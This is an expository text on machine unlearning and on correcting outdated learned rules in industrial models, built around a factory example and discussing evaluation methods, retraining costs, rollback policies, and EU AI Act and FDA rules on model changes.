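A model generates written reasoning as text, while a developer computes an attribution map from the network. But the penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* acts on input gradients, a kind of attribution map, so a clean gradient map afterwards mostly shows that the penalty worked on gradients. The pairs with a changed supplier are better evidence, as long as they weren't used in training. This objection doesn't apply to the harbour models, because they were never trained on their maps. It would apply if the explanations were included in the training objective, which Pujol Vidal and colleagues propose as a next step.

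### Removal and suppression

In research on language models, "unlearning" can mean removal or suppression. Removal takes the effect of chosen training data out of a model. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely but may leave intact everything in the model that produces them. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither guarantees the other. For example, a model retrained without any record of a phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned from other phone numbers what they look like. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", likewise points out that a model retrained without some text can still give similar answers if the remaining data contain the information.

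The argument also applies to rules, which other samples or a proxy can preserve after deletion. In the factory's model, the original rule is a weight of 3.04 on supplier B. Suppose a correction suppresses the rule by adding a second weight of −3.04 and leaving the first unchanged. Every prediction is then the same as in a model without the rule, so no paired test can distinguish the two models. If a later update halves only the second weight, the predicted risk for supplier B rises from 2% to 8.5%.

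Several studies have looked for traces of forgotten classes inside image networks. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), an unlearning method called SCRUB reduced a network's accuracy on forgotten classes to 0%, but a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activations could still recognise those classes about 75% of the time.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods by trying to restore the forgotten class inside the network. They identified internal features specific to that class, took their values from the original model, and moved the corrected model's values towards them with tenfold amplification. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 birds from 0% to 100% for one method that trains on random labels. Only resetting whole layers kept accuracy at 0% throughout. But accuracy also rose from 0% to between 96% and 100% in a model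 retrained without any birds, starting from a network pretrained on a large image collection.

Jang and colleagues take this to mean that useful features from pretraining survive retraining. That is plausible, but the test brings in information from the original model. A high score shows that the later layers can still use the bird features when the test supplies them, not that the corrected model would produce them unaided.

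A trace inside the network may already be a violation when the goal is privacy, but usually isn't when the goal is to remove a rule. A network that processes photographs of birds will represent the background somewhere, which does no harm unless it affects the answer. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) separates three easily confused outcomes: a small output, a readout that someone can recover, and a weaker contribution inside the network. In its experiments, changing a single bias term was sometimes enough to recover a suppressed output. So an internal trace isn't a failure by itself, but it is a reason to test what happens when the model changes.

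### Asking many times

Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Most tests of unlearning take only the likeliest word at each step. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled many answers instead. If $S_j$ is 1 when the $j$-th answer contains the forgotten fact and 0 otherwise, their measure is

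$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

which is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers gives the fact away. A fact that appears in only 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128. The table shows results for a benchmark of questions about invented authors, with fully random sampling.

| Chance that the fact appears | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
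| Original model | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO, a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| LoUK, another method | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model in the second row had never seen the facts, but it produced them for 62% of the questions when it had 128 attempts, presumably because many answers can be guessed. In another test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the retrained model correctly named a new Polish bus route, number 669, in one of 64 answers. Only scores above the retrained model's baseline are evidence of remembering, which complicates their conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. By that standard, NPO leaks somewhat and LoUK hardly at all. RULE scores far below the baseline, so it must have suppressed the right answers by teaching the model to avoid them.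 When sampling was much less random, the number of attempts made little difference.

A classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a test reveals nothing new. Checking only its decisions, however, can miss what remains of the rule. A model that predicts a 9.2% risk for supplier B accepts its parts, just as one that predicts 2% does, but it may still contain most of the excess risk the rule added, and a small update could push the prediction back over the limit. The factory should therefore record the predicted risk as well as the decision.

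If a language model writes the verdicts, repeated sampling does apply, and the useful measure is how much more often the model rejects a part when the record names supplier B. The worst of 128 answers is the wrong summary because one wrong rejection in 128 loses the factory only one part, whereas one answer is enough to leak a secret.

### Training the model again

Updating a model can unintentionally undo a correction. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the standard test for language models, which is to fine-tune the unlearned model on harmless data that contain none of the forgotten content and check whether the content comes back, as it often does. The paper's proposed explanation is that the new data resemble the forgotten text in sentence structure. In the benchmark *BLUR* (2025), every kind of harmless data reversed the unlearning to some extent, and more so when they overlapped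 with the data used for unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a case in which accuracy on the forgotten material had fallen from 78.9% to zero. Deliberate retraining brought it back to 78.2%, but storing the weights at lower precision, which can also disturb a model, did not.

These are findings about facts, and a rule isn't a fact. The mechanism behind them is more general, however. Write a network as $f(x) = W^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ are its internal features and $W$ is its last layer. One training step on a sample $x_i$ that changes only the last layer gives

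$$f^{+}(x) = f(x) - \eta\,\big(\phi(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x)\big)\,g_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The change at $x$ depends on how similar $x$ and $x_i$ look in terms of the features. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, use this to prove that two models can agree on every test input and still come apart after a single step, if their features differ.

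They also construct a case about a rule. The data contain an easy shortcut that always predicts the label and a harder feature that predicts it for most samples. In a small group of samples, the harder feature points to the wrong label just strongly enough to cancel its predictive value across the full data. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. If the developer deletes the small group and retrains, the shortcut becomes negligible and the model uses the harder feature. Unlearning by random labels doesn't produce this result, even with extra training on the retain set. If the small group makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the shortcut ends up $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$ times as strong as the harder feature, or about 50 times for a group of 1%. Gradient ascent eventually produces the same result as retraining but can take almost as long. The exact cancellation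 is artificial, so this proves only that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

Their experiments suggest that differences in features are not rare. They removed a fifth of CIFAR-100, corrected the model with eight methods, and fitted a new last layer to each model to recognise flowers. The retrained model scored 90.3% and the original 89.7%. The corrected models scored between 75.5% and 89.7%, with the random-labels method lowest. This kind of damage is easy to miss until someone uses the model for a new task.

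A sensible standard for passing is that the corrected model recovers no more than a retrained model does after the same further training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites this standard from earlier work on image models. In that work, fine-tuning on retained data alone restored accuracy on the forgotten data for most unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed robust.

The retrained model is a fair reference only if it doesn't follow the rule. The factory could use a model trained on its old data with the weight of 0.048 for supplier B's defective parts, after confirming with the paired test that this model treats the suppliers alike. It would then give both models the same update, for example a month of new parts from the other suppliers, and repeat the paired test. If the difference between suppliers grows more in the corrected model than in the reference, the correction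 had only hidden the rule.

The update data determine what the test can detect. Parts from the old period would teach the supplier rule to any model, including one that had never followed it, because the rule is true in those data. If the unlearned model and a model that never followed the rule both learn it during the update, the fault lies in the data the factory is about to train on.

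## Retraining and releasing a corrected model in industry

When the press restarts, the factory's engineer already knows that the supplier rule is wrong, but the model keeps applying it until someone has approved a correction, made it, tested it and released the corrected model. If 1,000 parts arrive each week, 100 of them from supplier B, the factory loses about 98 good parts for every week of delay.

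### Who may declare a rule wrong

The engineer knows about the press but usually can't change the model. A data scientist can retrain it, a quality manager answers for defects that reach customers, and an outside vendor may own the software. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner literature, lists fragmented ownership, siloed expertise and unclear accountability among the problems companies have with monitoring. Its sources include eight interview studies, which show that practitioners run into these problems but not how much time they lose to them.

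The engineer and the quality manager also face different risks. The engineer sees good parts being scrapped, while the manager would have to explain a defective part to a customer. "The press is fixed" isn't enough information for the manager to make a decision. A usable request includes the affected parts, the wrong prediction, the rate that should replace it, the date of the change and the evidence.

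A run of 29 sound parts, less than two working days' deliveries, is good evidence that supplier B belongs below the rejection limit. If supplier B's defect rate were still 10% or more, such a run would occur less than 5% of the time. Even at a true rate of 2%, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the 29 parts is defective, and the factory would then have to inspect more.

Automatic alarms are a poor substitute for the engineer's complaint. Dasari (2026) screened five public datasets for a study of retraining policies, *When to Retrain*. In one set of 590,000 card transactions, 190 of 428 features differed significantly between the first and second halves, but predictions didn't consistently get worse. ADWIN, a standard detector that monitors the error rate, used up its allowance of retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. In the factory, by contrast, no alarm goes off for errors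 on parts that it scraps without inspection.

### Rebuilding the old model first

Once the manager agrees, the data scientist should first retrain the model without the correction. If the result differs from the deployed model by more than repeated training runs differ from each other, something else has changed, such as a software library or the way the code fills in missing measurements. Without this check, the team can't tell which effects come from the correction.

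The check requires the exact training data, code, settings and software versions. Prototypes often start in notebooks, which mix code with its results and let users run the pieces in any order, so the final state may depend on steps that nobody wrote down. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, points to tools such as MLflow for tracking experiments and reports that companies that train on their own premises may face restrictions on which software they can use. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) studies the step from prototype to production through interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe. Interviews can reveal such obstacles, but they can't establish what share of companies could rebuild a model they have in use.

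Under a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, providers may in exceptional cases use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. They must delete those data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company that later wants to check whether the bias has returned will therefore need new data. If the original training data are gone as well, the company can only use correction methods that don't require them.

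### Waiting for samples from after the change

Evidence that a rule is wrong accumulates much faster than data for learning its replacement. At a 2% defect rate, supplier B delivers about two defective parts a week, so collecting 300, as many as the old data contained, would take about 150 weeks. The factory therefore needs to keep the old data. It can reweight those samples now to match the engineer's rate, and save the scarce new defective parts for testing.

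Dasari ran into the same shortage when looking for industrial data. In records from a wind farm, the years with enough positive labels were too close together to compare different periods, and none of six labeling methods solved this. On a set of pump measurements, the model was right more than 99.97% of the time both before and after an artificial change, so no retraining policy could have shown an advantage. The study used simulated data, network traffic and loans instead. Evidence on retraining after a change is therefore weakest for the kind of data factories have.

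Routine retraining may eventually remove the rule without a special correction. Suppose the factory retrains on the last ten weeks of data, in which 1,000 parts come from supplier B. The predicted risk falls below 10% once about 715 of those parts date from after the repair, which takes a little over seven weeks. This works only if the factory inspects a random sample of the rejected parts and weights the inspected parts to represent the rest.

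In Dasari's simulations of models that stay frozen between retrainings, retraining on a fixed schedule beat waiting for an alarm after both sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on artificial data and by up to 27 on network traffic. Error-rate alarms triggered most of their retrainings on noise before the change, and ADWIN missed gradual changes. Neither policy involved an engineer who knew the date of the repair. When the model also learned from every new sample, retraining made no practical difference, but that result assumes a simple linear model and labels that arrive immediately.

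### Measured costs and assumed costs

Computing time is the easiest part of retraining to measure, and for many industrial models it is short. Full retraining took about seven minutes for the power-transformer model and seven hours for the food-photograph model described earlier. The whole process takes longer because someone also has to prepare data, test the model and install it. Dasari cites industry reports of hours to days from start to finish, but the delays in the experiments are simulated.

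Delay can also reduce the number of times a company retrains its model. In one simulated set-up, a company may retrain 20 times over 10,000 time steps, or once every 500 steps. If training and installation take 520 steps, each retraining is still running when the next is due, so the company has to skip every other one and completes 10 instead of 20.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) makes the general point that the best schedule depends on the full cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future accuracy. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, put the trade-off into a formula. Over a period with $T$ predictions, the value of a policy is

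$$U = (\text{number of correct predictions}) - C_r N_r - C_a N_a - C_b N_b$$

where $N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ count how often the company retrains, alerts a person or rolls back to the previous model, and each $C$ is the cost of doing so once. One wrong prediction costs 1. By default an alert costs 5% as much as a retraining and a rollback 20%. These ratios are assumptions, although Sadeghian and colleagues also vary them.

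The factory can use the same approach with its own prices. Its rejection limit of 10% implies that a missed defect costs as much as nine wrongly scrapped parts. A corrected model saves 98 good parts a week but lets through two defects, for a net gain worth 80 parts. If retraining, testing and approval together cost as much as 500 parts, the correction pays for itself in just over six weeks. Routine retraining would have solved the problem only slightly later, so the correction is worthwhile mainly if the factory can make it quickly or doesn't retrain routinely.

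Downtime is the least documented cost. Retraining doesn't by itself stop a production line, because the old model can usually keep running while the new one trains, as it does in Dasari's simulations. Installing and testing the new model on the line might stop it. None of these studies measures the cost of such a stop, so a company would have to use its own figures.

### What to do in the meantime

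A hurried correction can do more damage than the unwanted rule. For example, relabeling supplier B's defective parts as good could teach the model to accept cracks. Three measures, each suited to different situations, can limit the harm while a proper correction is under way.

**Rolling back** means reinstating an earlier version of the model. It is the best choice when a recent update introduced the fault, for example because a broken sensor corrupted the new training data. It doesn't help with the supplier rule, because earlier versions of the model learned from the same faulty press.

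**Restricting the model's use** means no longer using it for the affected cases. This makes sense when mistakes are dangerous and staff can recognise those cases in advance. A hospital could keep using its pneumonia model for most patients but leave decisions about those with asthma to doctors alone. Restriction is less useful when nobody can tell which inputs trigger the rule, such as when the trigger is a faint watermark.

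**Sending cases to a person** keeps the model running but leaves the final decision to that person. In the factory, an inspector would check the 100 parts that supplier B delivers each week. At six minutes a part, this would take ten hours and save about 98 good parts. It would also produce the labels needed to correct the model and test the correction. The inspector should judge each part before seeing the model's verdict, since people tend to go along with a machine's suggestions. If the rule affected thousands of parts a day, inspection would become impractical, and replacing the supplier's name in the model's input, as Overlay does, would take less work.

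Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that combines retraining, alerts and rollbacks. It retrains only if a detector reports a change, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. If the detector reports a change but one of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts a person and leaves the model in place. Each new model has to pass a trial, called a canary, on part of the live data before it takes over.

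After a rollback, the policy waits before it retrains. If the new model was simply worse than the old one, a serious further decline can end the wait early. If the incoming data were corrupted, the wait continues until they are clean again or a long time limit expires. The policy can check for corruption without waiting for labels because the check requires only the inputs.

The researchers had predicted that this policy would never be meaningfully worse than simpler ones and would often be better. Their tests on 13 data streams did not support this. When retraining costs were low, policies that retrained often performed better. At higher costs, the combined policy beat alarm-triggered retraining, regular retraining and doing nothing on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs for each. On the stream designed to show the value of rollbacks after data corruption, the policy did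 roll back but still performed worse than policies that retrained. It did avoid many needless retrainings, retraining between an eighth and a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy before a real change occurred.

During the canary trial of a new model, the old one keeps making mistakes. When a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. Retraining in a factory costs far more than one scrapped part, so this result is a reason to keep the trial short there rather than to skip it.

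### Releasing the model among systems tuned to the old one

A canary that receives a random 5% of the factory's parts would process about 50 a week, only five of them from supplier B. Collecting 29 parts from supplier B would take almost six weeks. The factory should instead run the trial on supplier B's parts, plus enough ordinary and cracked parts to reveal new errors.

A better model can still cause problems in processes that adapted to the old one. Suppose the purchasing department knows that the old model rejects about one part in ten, so it orders 11% more than the factory needs. After the correction, nearly all parts pass and stock piles up, even though neither the model nor the ordering system is faulty on its own.

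Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an invented hospital example with higher stakes. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses this score to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide how quickly to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. Retraining also changes the distribution of the scores, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

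A correction like removing the asthma rule would have this effect by design, because it raises the scores of a whole group of patients. Running the old and new models on the same cases would show which scores move and by how much. The company can then feed the new scores into copies of the other systems before release. Schnurr's example shows how the problem could arise, but not how often it does.

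### Approval under the EU AI Act

A correction may also require new approval. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain purposes in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the first group and from 2 August 2028 for the second.

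Many inspection models will fall outside these duties. Under the amended Article 6 of the AI Act, AI that a company uses solely for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. The amendment also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

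For a high-risk system, the main question is whether a correction is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. This assessment checks that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. Under Article 3(23), as Schnurr explains it, a change is substantial if the provider (the company responsible for the system) did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties, so a company that edits a purchased model should first find out whether the edit is substantial.

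Removing an unwanted rule rarely changes what a system is for, so whether the change counts as substantial usually depends on how it affects compliance. A correction that raises average accuracy but makes the model worse for one group of people could count as substantial. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. Schnurr considers periodic retraining on new data of the same kind a grey area, and lists unlearning among the changes that may alter a system's risks. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines when he wrote in June 2026.

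Schnurr argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, which published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient reading. Still, the periodic check would address the obvious danger of that reading, that a large change could escape the rule as a series of small ones.

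If a new assessment is necessary, the provider may not have to start from the beginning. EU guidance on product rules, which Schnurr uses as a template, doesn't require new tests for aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. But the provider of a retrained network must first compare the old and new models on ordinary and rare cases to show which aspects are unaffected.

For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the AI Act will generally apply only if their design changes significantly after that date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore be tempted to leave an unwanted rule in place, because correcting it might bring an exempt system under the law. It is debatable whether new weights in an otherwise unchanged network count as a significant design change. A company can avoid the question by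 correcting known faults before the duties begin.

The AI Act also gives providers a reason to correct their models, because it requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) suggest that unlearning mislabeled or outdated samples could help providers meet this duty. They think the largest hurdle is probably finding all the responsible samples. Finding some of them might be enough, because the law requires accuracy, not the removal of every trace of those samples. However, the experiments with planted patches showed that a partial forget set can leave the harm untouched.

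### Plans approved in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for future changes together with the device itself. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
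- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and install each change, with criteria for passing fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current guidance, issued in August 2025, names retraining on new data as a suitable change, provided the data come from the intended patients and contain the same type of input. It recommends a limited number of modifications, each specific enough to test. If a retrained model misses a criterion, the manufacturer has departed from the plan and would probably need a new application to release the model. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised such plans in all three of its main approval routes for devices.

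| | EU AI Act | FDA plan |
|---|---|---|
| When the company sets out the change | In the initial conformity assessment | In the application for the device |
| Who reviews it | The provider itself or an outside body, depending on the system | The agency |
| Retraining on new data of the same kind | A grey area unless planned in advance | Suitable for a plan |
| Significant change outside the plan | New assessment if it affects compliance or purpose | Probably a new application |

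It is easier for a plan to cover a method of correction than a particular rule, because nobody knows in advance which rule will become outdated. For instance, a manufacturer could describe how it will retrain the model after a hospital changes its treatment, but a plan to remove any rule its experts dislike is too vague to test.

If the protocol only requires the new model to match the old one's accuracy on stored hospital records, a model without the asthma rule could fail, and the approved procedure would then keep the fault in place. A better protocol would also test the model on cases where a suspect rule gives the wrong answer, and would state in advance which result counts when the two tests disagree.

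### Functional safety

Functional safety standards apply to systems that people rely on to prevent injury, such as a control that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. Under the general international standard, IEC 61508, modifying a system means repeating part of its development. An authorised person must approve the request. Engineers then analyse which safety functions the change could affect, return to the earliest affected stage of development, and repeat the checks from there. They must also record what they changed and why.

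This procedure suits conventional software, in which engineers can often show that a change affects only certain modules. Retraining changes nearly every weight in a network, so engineers can seldom rule out an effect on any given prediction. Even editing a single weight can alter every prediction that depends on it. A company may therefore have to retest the whole model after a small correction.

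The factory can reduce this burden by keeping the safety function outside the model. If a separate, fixed check rejects every cracked part, the factory can correct the supplier rule without putting that protection at risk. It still has to show that the model can't override the check.

### Removing one company from a shared model

Some developers prepare for later removal before they train the model. In federated learning, each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting weights. In the simplest version, a server then averages them:

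$$w^{(t+1)} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k^{(t)}$$

Here $w_k^{(t)}$ are the weights from company $k$ in round $t$, $n_k$ is its number of samples and $n$ is the total. The companies start the next round from this average. If one of them leaves, the others can't remove its influence just by subtracting its last set of weights, because they have been training from models it helped to shape ever since its first round.

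Fraunhofer ISST, a software research institute in Dortmund, and Fujitsu Research presented a method for removing a departing company's contribution from a jointly trained model at the Hannover Messe trade fair in April 2026. The method goes back through the stored training history to the point where that company first contributed data, and resumes training from there without the company. The resulting model contains nothing from the departed company, and training doesn't have to start from scratch.

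How much work this saves depends on when the company joined. If it joined in round 80 of 100, the others repeat about 20 rounds, but they repeat all 100 if it was there from the start. The slices in SISA training have the same limit.

The developers accept some loss of quality. Florian Zimmer of Fraunhofer says "a certain loss in the quality of the results" is unavoidable in some applications, but expects further training to make up for it over time. Janosch Haber of Fujitsu Research says a partner's departure generally has hardly any negative impact. Their announcement gives no figures for accuracy, time or storage to show which description is closer to the truth.

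Their own example suggests that the loss could be large for some types of failure. Several companies use the same model of milling machine. One contributes data on motor failures and another on broken milling heads. If the second company leaves and no other has recorded a broken head, the new model can't learn to predict one, and further training won't help until another company records one.

The method removes one company's contribution to the model, which may not remove the unwanted rule. If the model learned a false rule from one company's faulty sensor, removing that company's data is a sensible correction, though it also discards whatever else the company contributed. A rule that appears in every company's data will remain. For example, if all the companies bought parts from supplier B while the press was faulty, the model would still reject supplier B's parts after any one company's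 data was removed.

### Visual inspection designed for removal

An inspection system that serves several manufacturers should learn from all of them what a scratch looks like, but one of them may later ask for a confidential product to be forgotten. *Causal continual unlearning with disentangled anomaly representations for private industrial vision* (Iqbal, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this situation, called CaDIU. It separates general features of defects from features specific to one client's products, so that it can delete the client's features and keep the general ones. It also tracks how information passes between stages of an inspection line, because a later stage may retain what an earlier one has deleted.

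Iqbal and colleagues tested CaDIU on four standard inspection datasets, including the MVTec AD images used in the memory bank study. They report a fidelity of at least 0.96 for the general defect features and a leakage score of at most 0.03. These scores measure how well the system separates and removes information. Before relying on the system, a factory would also need to know how often it misses defects or raises false alarms, which can't be read directly from these scores.

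The design also requires someone to decide before training what might later need to be removed. Clients are an obvious choice because they are named in contracts that end. Unwanted rules are harder to anticipate. A factory that had stored each supplier's influence separately could have removed supplier B's after the repair, but this would have helped little if the outdated rule had concerned a sensor, a material or a night shift.
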